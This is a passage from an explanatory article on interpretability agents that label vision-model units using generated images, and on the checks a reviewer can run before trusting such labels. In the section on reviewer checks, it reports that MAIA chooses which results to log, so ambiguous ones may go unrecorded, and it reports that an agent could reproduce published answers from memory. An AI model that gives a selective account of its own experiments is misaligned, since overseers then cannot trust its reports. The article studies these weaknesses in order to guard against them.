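| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

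On generated images, LINE is well ahead in every comparison. On photographs, DnD is ahead for both models trained on Places365. DnD's lead of 0.021 for ResNet50 is about 2.7 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

DnD also uses a text-to-image model to produce its labels, so this comparison isn't simply between methods with and without generated images. A likelier cause is that LINE's scoreboard begins with ImageNet's classes, which are mostly objects and animals, even when the tested model learned to recognise scenes. DnD's labels also tend to be broad. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider this a weakness and give the example "various perched creatures", but a broad label may fit more of the photographs that moderately activate a unit.

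DnD scored poorly on ViT-B/16 and DINOv3, partly because of a bug in its cropping code, so its results show what bad labels score. Its average MAD was 0.60 for ViT-B/16 and 0.47 for DINOv3, compared with 2.12 and 2.05 for LINE. If the generator raised scores for all pictures, it would have raised DnD's too, so this general effect is probably no larger than about half a standard deviation in these layers. The generator could still have a larger effect for particular concepts, and LINE's search would favour those concepts.

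The correlations look alarmingly low, but even a perfect label could have a low correlation if it names something rare. Let p be the share of photographs that show the named thing, d₁ the number of standard deviations by which they raise the unit's activation, and d₂ the number by which they raise SigLIP's rating. If p is small and the activations and ratings are otherwise unrelated, the correlation is approximately

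r ≈ p × d₁ × d₂.

A single ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation photographs, so with d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 4 the correlation would be only 0.012. Replacing SigLIP's ratings with a perfect yes or no for each photograph would raise it to about 0.09. LINE's labels could therefore be right even though their average correlation is 0.047. That average is higher than 0.012, probably because the unit and SigLIP both respond partly to related scenes, such as a gym where no one is lifting weights.

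Incomplete labels also keep the correlation down. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared several versions of LINE, averaged over the same six models:

| Version of LINE | AUC on generated images | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the ten starting concepts, no search | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Full search with Stable Diffusion XL | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| Full search with FLUX.1-dev | 0.93 | 0.046 |
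| Top three concepts from the full search, joined | 0.96 | 0.072 |

Joining three concepts into one label raised the correlation by half but the AUC by only 0.01. For DINOv3, the correlation rose from 0.032 to 0.047 while the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.92. The longer labels describe the units' behaviour on photographs better, but CoSy's scores barely reflect the improvement.

The first two rows are less favourable to LINE. Ten rounds of proposing concepts and generating pictures raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but left the correlation almost unchanged. For three of the six models, the correlation was higher without the search. Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that LINE's search maximises a quantity close to CoSy's scores, which are only weakly related to the correlation. They suggest that future versions might do better by maximising scores that pass the tests of Oikarinen, Yan and Weng. These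 results suggest that the search mostly improved performance on generated images.

Generated images can also lead researchers to reject a good label. For one unit in a ResNet18 trained on Places365, LINE's pictures of a "swim suit" averaged an activation of 5.52, about twice the level that only 1% of photographs exceed. But the same label scored an AUC of 0.42, below chance, on CoSy's pictures, which came from the same generator. Two other methods had labelled the unit "swimwear" and "swimsuit", and those labels also scored 0.50 or lower. Since three methods agreed, the label is probably right and the test pictures unsuitable. LINE varies the angle, but CoSy's standard prompt specifies a close-up, which may show the fabric without the person or the pool.

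### SAIA's conclusions on real photographs

Li and colleagues took five of SAIA's conclusions about existing models and, for each, looked for real photographs with and without the relevant attribute. SAIA had concluded, for example, that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The table gives the difference in average score between photographs with the attribute and those without it.

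| Model and object | Difference on generated images | Difference on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.21 | 0.42 |

All five differences have the same direction on photographs as on generated images, which would happen once in 32 times if each direction were a coin toss. This supports SAIA's conclusions better than any number of further generated images would. But the effects on CLIP were smaller on photographs, almost zero for the wine glass, while those on YOLOv8 were larger.

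The photographs weren't matched in other respects, which may explain part of the growth. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk may also be smaller, further away or partly hidden behind parked cars. Li and colleagues don't report how many photographs they used. They also checked output scores rather than units inside a network, where generator effects could be larger.

### Benchmarks with known answers

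Researchers can score an explanation without images if they already know what the unit responds to. Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units, for which this is known, from the object detector Grounded DINO. The detector looks for the unit's concept in each picture, and its confidence is used as the unit's activation. A second model, SAM, outlines the object for the activation map. Some units respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one only when another is present.

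Human judges preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's 73% of the time, and labels written by people to MILAN's 83% of the time. They found little difference between MAIA's labels and those written by people. The two percentages cover different sets of units, because people labelled only a quarter of the units.

The 130 models in SAIA's benchmark work in a similar way. Grounding DINO detects the object, such as a tie. SigLIP, or the face-analysis model FairFace, then checks for an attribute, such as whether the wearer is a man. If the attribute is missing, the benchmark model returns a reduced score. GPT-4 compared the agents' conclusions with the known attribute. For models that depend strongly on the attribute, it chose SAIA's conclusion over each of three alternatives about 60% of the time.

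These benchmarks are good tests of whether an agent can design experiments and reason from the results, but they probably can't expose most generator effects. This is an inference from how the benchmarks work, and neither group of researchers tested it. An artificial bow tie unit responds to whatever Grounded DINO, a detector trained to recognise objects in a wide range of pictures, recognises as a bow tie. Rott Shaham and colleagues kept only concepts that the detector could find reliably. A real unit may respond to bow ties and also to the smooth texture or even lighting of generated pictures. An artificial unit has no such second preference unless the detector has one, so an agent loses no points if it never checks.

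Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial units can't imitate units that detect edges, or units that respond to a pattern shared by different objects, such as the spokes of a wheel and the petals of a flower. Generated images may be least reliable for units like these.

The benchmarks can still reveal some problems with image tools. In the earlier test with a tie detector, SAIA needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. But that problem was in the content of the pictures, which a concept detector can register. To test for generator effects, a benchmark would need units built to have them, such as a bow tie unit whose activation also rises when a separate detector classifies the picture as generated. The right answer would be "bow ties, and generated pictures in general", and an agent could reach it only by comparing generated pictures with photographs.

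### Verification with an activation rate

Output scores are real units with known labels, since each has a class name. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, used them as one test of SIEVE, a labelling method. SIEVE first looks for units with a clear preference by comparing the 99th percentile of each unit's activations with the median. It then takes the 20 photographs that activate the unit most strongly, crops them to the region where the unit responded and groups similar crops. CLIP picks two concepts for each group from a fixed list. Stable Diffusion then generates pictures of each concept, and SIEVE calculates the activation rate, which is the share of those pictures that strongly activate the unit.

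The last step can catch mistakes. For one unit in ResNet-18, the photographs suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Photographs of curly-haired dogs with round muzzles could not show which feature activated the unit. The activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beards, so SIEVE rejected the beards.

SIEVE's concepts had an average activation rate of 86% for ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. But SIEVE discards concepts with low activation rates, so part of that lead comes from choosing and judging labels by the same measure.

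SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect were almost tied on output scores, where Ji and colleagues compared each label with the true class name. SIEVE's average text similarity to the class name was 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect's was 0.787 with one list of concepts, and CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead with another. These comparisons don't confirm anything like a 28-point advantage, though inner units may leave more room for improvement. Ji and colleagues generate the test pictures to be independent of the photographs that suggested the label, but they acknowledge that the generator's training data may still influence the result.

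### Right answers without good experiments

Even a correct label doesn't prove that the agent's experiments were sound. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language models, without images, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. The team included several of MAIA's designers. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, works out what individual components do in a given task. They compared its explanations with those in six published analyses, and at first it seemed to do well.

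The published answers were not always reliable. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues ran 150 new texts through the model, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The agent had found no consistent pattern of this kind, so it lost marks in the comparison for a reasonable conclusion.

Claude could also produce some of the answers from memory. When asked about one of the published analyses, it listed the components and their functions without running any experiments. To test whether the agent needed its experimental results, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into them. Accuracy changed little at first but fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mix, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success.

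An agent that tests vision models is less likely to have memorised its answers, since few researchers have published labels for individual units. But an agent told that a tie detector has a hidden bias might still guess "men" before seeing any images. Li and colleagues included models with reversed stereotypes, such as a detector that scores ties higher when women wear them, and SAIA's conclusions predicted these models' scores less well. Guessing from stereotypes could explain the difference, but so could an image generator that rarely produces such unusual combinations.

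Scores for the final answer also don't measure how the agent reached it. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered at once. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, many of them to test its hypotheses on new prompts, yet the two systems scored about the same. Similarly, if a unit's exemplars all show bow ties, an agent can write "bow ties" without generating any images and pass a predictive test. A high score is then evidence that the label predicts the test images, but not that the agent's own generated images contributed to the label.

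Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two components have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to judge whether the agent had grouped components correctly. In four of five tasks, groups that did well on this check also tended to match the experts' groups. The check applies to groupings, not descriptions, so it can't replace a test of what a label predicts about new photographs.

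## What should a reviewer ask for before relying on agent-made images?

A reviewer usually receives an agent's label for a unit with a few images and the unit's activation on each. The agent picked those images after settling on the label. They may persuade the reviewer more than they should, because a picture can make a claim feel true without adding evidence for it.

### Pictures that make claims feel true

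In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) showed students the names of celebrities and asked them to judge quickly whether a claim about each was true. For some students the claim was "This famous person is alive", and for others it was "This famous person is dead". Half the names came with a photograph of the person at work, such as a politician at a podium, which didn't show whether the person was still alive. Students were more inclined to answer "true" when they saw a photograph, whichever claim they were judging.

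In further experiments, photographs had the same effect on difficult trivia, such as whether macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Short written descriptions of the celebrities worked about as well as photographs, so an agent's report might be just as persuasive with vivid descriptions in place of its images. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) favour the explanation that a picture makes the subject of a claim easier to think about, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the claim is true.

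Most later studies found the effect, but it is small. King-Nyberg (2025), in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, confirmed it in six preregistered experiments and estimated its typical size in earlier work at about 0.2 standard deviations. Publication bias may have inflated that figure. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) found that the effect lasted 48 hours. *A picture corrects a thousand words* (2024) did not reproduce it, either immediately or after 48 hours.

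These experiments tested quick answers to general knowledge questions, so they apply only loosely to an expert who can spend an afternoon on an agent's report. King-Nyberg found some evidence that photographs influence fast decisions more than slow ones. Newman and colleagues found no significant effect for familiar celebrities or easy trivia, which suggests that photographs have less influence on people who already know the subject. But even an expert on vision models knows nothing in advance about a particular unit, and in that respect is like a student judging an unfamiliar name.

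The effect also seems to depend on comparison. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, Newman, Garry and colleagues found it when people saw some claims with photographs and some without, but not when each person saw only one kind. A reviewer who reads a mixture of illustrated and plain reports may therefore be more easily swayed by the pictures than one whose reports all have them.

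Unlike these photographs, an agent's images have activations that are real evidence. But seeing an image can make a reviewer more confident than its activation justifies, and in the studies where people predicted activations, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. To guard against this, a reviewer can borrow from the celebrity experiment by putting a rival label, such as "pets in costume", above the same images and asking whether they look just as convincing.

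### Eight checks, in order

A reviewer should ask for the full log first, because the other checks depend on it. Testing the label on unused photographs should come last, because the test is fair only if the label is already fixed.

| | Ask for | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every image the agent tested, with its activation | The agent showed only the images that fit its label |
| 2 | A description of each image by a judge who has not seen the prompt | The image doesn't show what the agent asked for |
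| 3 | Photographs with and without the feature | The feature matters only in generated images |
| 4 | Images without the feature from the same generator | The generator raised the activation |
| 5 | Sham edits | Editing itself changed the activation |
| 6 | The main comparison repeated with a second generator | The result depends on one generator's habits |
| 7 | Images that activate the unit weakly or moderately | The label covers only part of what the unit responds to |
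| 8 | A test on photographs that nobody has used yet | The label fits only the images that suggested it |

An agent's log may be incomplete. Rott Shaham and colleagues tell MAIA to log results after each experiment but let it choose which ones, such as those that clearly support or refute a hypothesis, so ambiguous results can go unrecorded. It is better for the function that runs the tested model to keep the record, since every image has to pass through it to get an activation. That function can save every image with its prompt, random seed and activation. The reviewer can then see how many attempts preceded a striking image, which matters because the highest of many activations is high partly by luck.

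MAIA can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe images independently, and Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it does so when earlier hypotheses have failed or the images are complicated. It therefore seems least likely to ask when the images appear to confirm its hypothesis, which is when confirmation bias can do the most harm. A reviewer should get descriptions of all the images, or a random sample, from a judge who sees neither prompts nor activations. The judge should see whole images, because a failed edit may lie outside the region that MAIA highlights.

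The photographs with and without the feature should match in other ways, for example by all being portraits.

Disagreement between two generators is more informative than agreement. Agreement may come from a bias that both generators share, such as drawing a man for "a person in a tie". But if a feature raises a unit's activation with one generator and not with the other, something other than the feature must be affecting the activation.

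The reviewer can find moderate cases by running a set of photographs through the model and drawing a few at random from several levels of activation. Photographs that activate the unit fairly strongly but don't show the labeled feature are the most useful, because they may reveal what the label leaves out. If the reviewer changes the label after the final test, they need to test the new one on another set of unused photographs.

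### How a study of monkey neurons tested its descriptions

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to neurons in the macaque visual cortex. The team, which included Rott Shaham from the MAIA project, described 438 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 205 in V4, a later area where many neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture.

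The researchers could not show a monkey a million pictures, so they used "digital twins", networks trained on recordings from the monkeys to predict each neuron's response to any image. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins and kept the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted response for each neuron. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google model, described each photograph in detail from a prompt that did not mention the neuron, then used those descriptions to write a hypothesis about the neuron. For one V4 neuron, the hypothesis was that it responds to a prominent, high-contrast shape like an eye.

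The researchers tested the hypotheses on new images. Gemini turned each hypothesis into several prompts, and Imagen 4.0, a text-to-image model, generated the pictures. Because descriptions rarely specify where a feature should appear or how large it should be, a search then moved, rotated and resized each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. A hypothesis passed if the neuron's response to its best picture was in the top or bottom 5% of its responses to photographs. For comparison, they ran the same search on random photographs.

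| Area | Aim of the pictures | Neurons tested | Passed, generated from the hypothesis | Passed, random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Activate | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | Suppress | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | Activate | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | Suppress | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The comparison images were photographs, so the gap for activating pictures could partly reflect how neurons respond to generated images in general. Pictures generated from another neuron's hypothesis would have been a better control. The suppressing pictures partly make up for this because they came from the same generator, and a generator effect that raised every response could not also have pushed the responses of almost all the tested V4 neurons into their bottom 5%. This evidence is weaker in V1, where suppression often failed.

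Each result also counts only the neuron's best picture after the search, so it shows that the hypothesis can lead to a picture with an extreme response, but not how a typical picture would do. The generated pictures for the eye-like neuron failed to show that its response changes little with background colour.

Lad and colleagues point out that Gemini, Imagen and the digital twins all learned from pictures much like ImageNet's, and that the photographs they searched also came from ImageNet. Agreement among the models may therefore partly reflect this overlap. The researchers also haven't shown the generated pictures to a monkey. They studied only neurons whose responses the twins predicted fairly well, and similar twins have held up in experiments on living animals, but they call direct recording an essential next step. Like a reviewer's final test on unused photographs, it would check the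 description against the thing it is meant to describe.

### Combining a few photographs with many generated images

A reviewer may have only a dozen suitable photographs but be able to generate thousands of images. The generated images may add useful information, but if they are misleading, counting them as photographs can make the reviewer confident in a wrong conclusion. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for using both kinds of image that limits how much misleading generated images can distort the result.

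The rule works with any standard test of whether a feature makes a difference. Such a test returns a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. The reviewer chooses the usual limit on false positives, α, and a small extra allowance, ε, and then tests three times:

1. the photographs alone, at the limit α
2. the photographs alone, at the looser limit α + ε
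3. the photographs and generated images together, at the limit α

The reviewer concludes that the feature has an effect if

p(photographs) ≤ α, or both p(together) ≤ α and p(photographs) ≤ α + ε.

With α = 5% and ε = 2%, a result of p = 0.06 from the photographs alone narrowly misses the usual limit, but strong support from the generated images is enough to accept the effect. If the photographs give p = 0.20, the effect can't be accepted, however many generated images support it.

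The guarantee holds because both ways of accepting the effect require the photographs alone to give a p-value of at most α + ε. If the feature makes no difference in photographs, that happens at most 7% of the time in this example, however misleading the generated images are. Allowing the extra 2 percentage points of risk gives the reviewer a better chance of detecting a real effect. The photographs must be drawn at random from the kind of images the claim covers, so exemplars the agent selected don't qualify.

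Bashari and colleagues tested the rule on an attention head, a component of a vision transformer that gathers information from different patches of the picture. Earlier researchers had reported that head 6 in layer 22 of a CLIP model responds strongly to animals. For each image, Bashari and colleagues measured how closely the head's output for each patch lined up with CLIP's representation of "a photo of an animal", ignored the sign, and averaged over patches. They compared three kinds of dog with lighters, tennis balls and stinkhorn fungi. The real images came from ImageNet. FLUX.1 generated 2,000 synthetic images of each class, and each trial used a sample of 100 of them. They set α at 10% and ε at 5%.

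At the 10% limit, the combined rule detected the difference more often than photographs alone did. With 45 or more photographs, both detected it almost every time, so the generated images were unnecessary.

They then compared objects with fungi, two groups that contained no animals. The head's scores were similar for both groups in photographs but clearly differed in generated images, and a test on the generated images alone produced false positives very often. An agent that worked only with FLUX.1 could have reported a preference that doesn't exist in photographs. The combined rule kept false positives below 10%.

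The generated images contributed little in this experiment. The combined rule had the same power as testing the photographs alone at the looser 15% limit, and a similar rate of false positives, so a reviewer could have relaxed the limit and skipped the generator. The rule has an advantage when the generated images are faithful, because faithful images usually don't support a false claim, which keeps the error rate close to α. The statistics limit the chance of seeing a difference where there is none, but they can't show that "animal" is the right label for what the head responds to. The only animals in the experiment were dogs, so a head that responds only to dogs would have passed.

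A reviewer can learn little from how an image looks, as another experiment by Bashari and colleagues shows. They used 1,000 FLUX images of each of 30 ImageNet classes to decide how many possible labels a classifier should list so that the list would include the right one 95% of the time. The generated Siberian huskies looked realistic, but lists based on them included the right label for only 61% of real husky photographs. For the admiral, a butterfly, the lists included the right label for only 0.2% of real photographs. The lists fell short of 95% for 18 of the 30 classes. With the combined rule and 15 photographs of each class, the lists included the right label at least 93% of the time for every class, as the guarantee requires.

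### An audit of four images

Suppose an agent reports that a unit detects bow ties and supports the claim with four images. The numbers in this audit are invented.

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Generated boy in a bow tie | 8.1 |
| Generated cat in a bow tie | 7.6 |
| Photograph of a dog in a bow tie | 6.2 |
| The same photograph, edited to replace the bow tie with a plain collar | 3.1 |

The agent also reports that random photographs have an average activation of 0.9. The evidence looks strong because three different bow tie wearers activate the unit and replacing the bow tie halves the activation.

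The full log contains 14 images generated from prompts that mention a bow tie. Their average activation is 6.0, and the agent showed the top two. A judge who hasn't seen the prompts finds a bow tie in 12 of them. The other two show long neckties, with activations of 3.2 and 2.8. Without those two, the average rises to 6.5, so this check supports the agent's case. But the judge also mentions a close-up face in nearly every description, which is another possible cause for the reviewer to test.

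The reviewer therefore collects 40 photographs of people and pets in bow ties and 40 similar portraits without bow ties. Both generators also produce portraits of each kind. For the editing test, the reviewer takes ten of the bow tie photographs and compares sham edits, which keep the bow tie, with edits that replace it.

| Comparison | With bow tie | Without bow tie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
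| Photographs | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| First generator | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Edited photographs | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Second generator | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The agent's comparison of generated bow ties with random photographs gives 6.5 − 0.9 = 5.6. The new averages split that figure into three parts:

5.6 = (2.0 − 0.9) + (4.2 − 2.0) + (6.5 − 4.2) = 1.1 + 2.2 + 2.3

Even without a bow tie, portraits activate the unit 1.1 more than random photographs do. Generated portraits raise activation by another 2.2, either because of the generator or because of differences in content that the reviewer didn't match. The bow tie accounts for only 2.3. The edited dog also gave too large an estimate of the effect, since activation fell by 3.1, compared with an average fall of 1.9 after accounting for sham edits.

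The bow tie nevertheless affects the unit's activation by roughly 2 points, and the four estimates of this effect agree well. If the activations in each group of photographs have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate from photographs runs from about 1.4 to 2.8, and the other three estimates fall inside it.

Next, the reviewer draws 50 photographs at random from those with activations between 3 and 5. Nine show bow ties, 16 show hair ribbons or gift bows, and the other 25 have nothing obvious in common. Additional photographs of ribbons and gift bows average 3.9, while butterflies, which have a similar outline, average 1.1. The label "bow ties" was therefore too specific. Size also matters, since the ten photographs with the smallest bow ties average only 2.2, barely more than portraits without one.

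For the final test, the reviewer fixes the label as "large bows" and takes 100 pairs of similar photographs from a dataset that neither the agent nor the reviewer has used. Only one photograph in each pair shows a large bow. The photograph with the bow activates the unit more in 81 pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. But in a random sample of the dataset's other photographs that activate the unit above 4, only a third show a bow of any kind.

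The agent claimed that the unit detects bow ties, but the reviewer can now support a more limited claim. A bow tie raises the unit's activation by about 2 points in portraits, other large bows also activate it, and most of the photographs that strongly activate it show something else.

### Checking thousands of units

Nobody can carry out an audit like this for every unit in a large model. But some of the checks take almost no more compute for a thousand units than for one, because a single pass through the model returns every unit's activations.

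A reviewer can build a shared collection of test images. It might contain photographs and generated images of the same few hundred subjects, plus a few hundred photographs with their sham edits. Running the collection through the model once gives an estimate of how much the generator and the editor each typically shift every unit's activation. These estimates are averages over many subjects, so they can miss an effect specific to one subject, such as bow ties. A unit needs its own controls if its typical shift is large compared with the effect the agent reports.

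Sharing control images across units saves considerable computing time for a system such as LINE, which generates about 100 images per unit and spends most of its computing time on them. A separate control for every image would nearly double the total computing time. A shared collection of 2,000 control images adds only 2% to the 100,000 images that LINE would generate for a thousand units.

Three checks are worth keeping for every unit. A full log needs only storage space, the work of building the shared collection is spread over all the units, and a test on unused photographs can run automatically if another model labels which of them show the named feature. That model will make mistakes, so a person should check some of its labels. The reviewer can reserve the second generator, the matched edits and the search through moderate cases for units that matter to a decision, such as those someone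 plans to remove from a model.

A reviewer can estimate how many labels are wrong by fully auditing a random sample of units. If none of the labels in a sample of 60 are wrong, fewer than 5% of all labels are probably wrong, since a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). If 12 labels in a sample of 100 are wrong, the rate for the whole set is probably between 6% and 20%. The sample has to be random because an agent's showcase examples will be better than average.

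Testing many units also produces many false positives. If 10,000 labels were all wrong, about 500 would still pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. A version of Bashari and colleagues' rule limits the chance of even one false positive among many tests. With 10,000 units, though, the simplest correction would require a p-value of 0.000005 for each, which takes far more photographs than most reviewers will have. For a large set of labels, estimating the share that are wrong is usually more practical than trying to rule out every error.

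### Do agents still need human supervision?

Rott Shaham and colleagues wrote in 2024 that MAIA "augments, but does not replace, human oversight of AI systems". They thought a person was still needed to catch confirmation bias, conclusions drawn from too few images, and failures of the image tools. They warned that MAIA's failure to find a problem isn't evidence that there is none. It may report no bias in a classifier because it didn't generate the images that would reveal one.

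Later systems have automated part of the supervision. SAIA, for example, tests its own conclusions, but an effect of the image generator could survive that test. In 2026, LINE's researchers still wanted a person to inspect edited images. Lad and colleagues, writing the same year, expect agents to take over much of the searching while researchers still decide what counts as a discovery.

None of this measures how many errors a reviewer would still find in the work of an agent built on a current model. MAIA's language model dates from 2023, and newer ones probably design better experiments. A more capable agent could run its own controls, but it would still need photographs to check whether its generated images had led it to a wrong conclusion.
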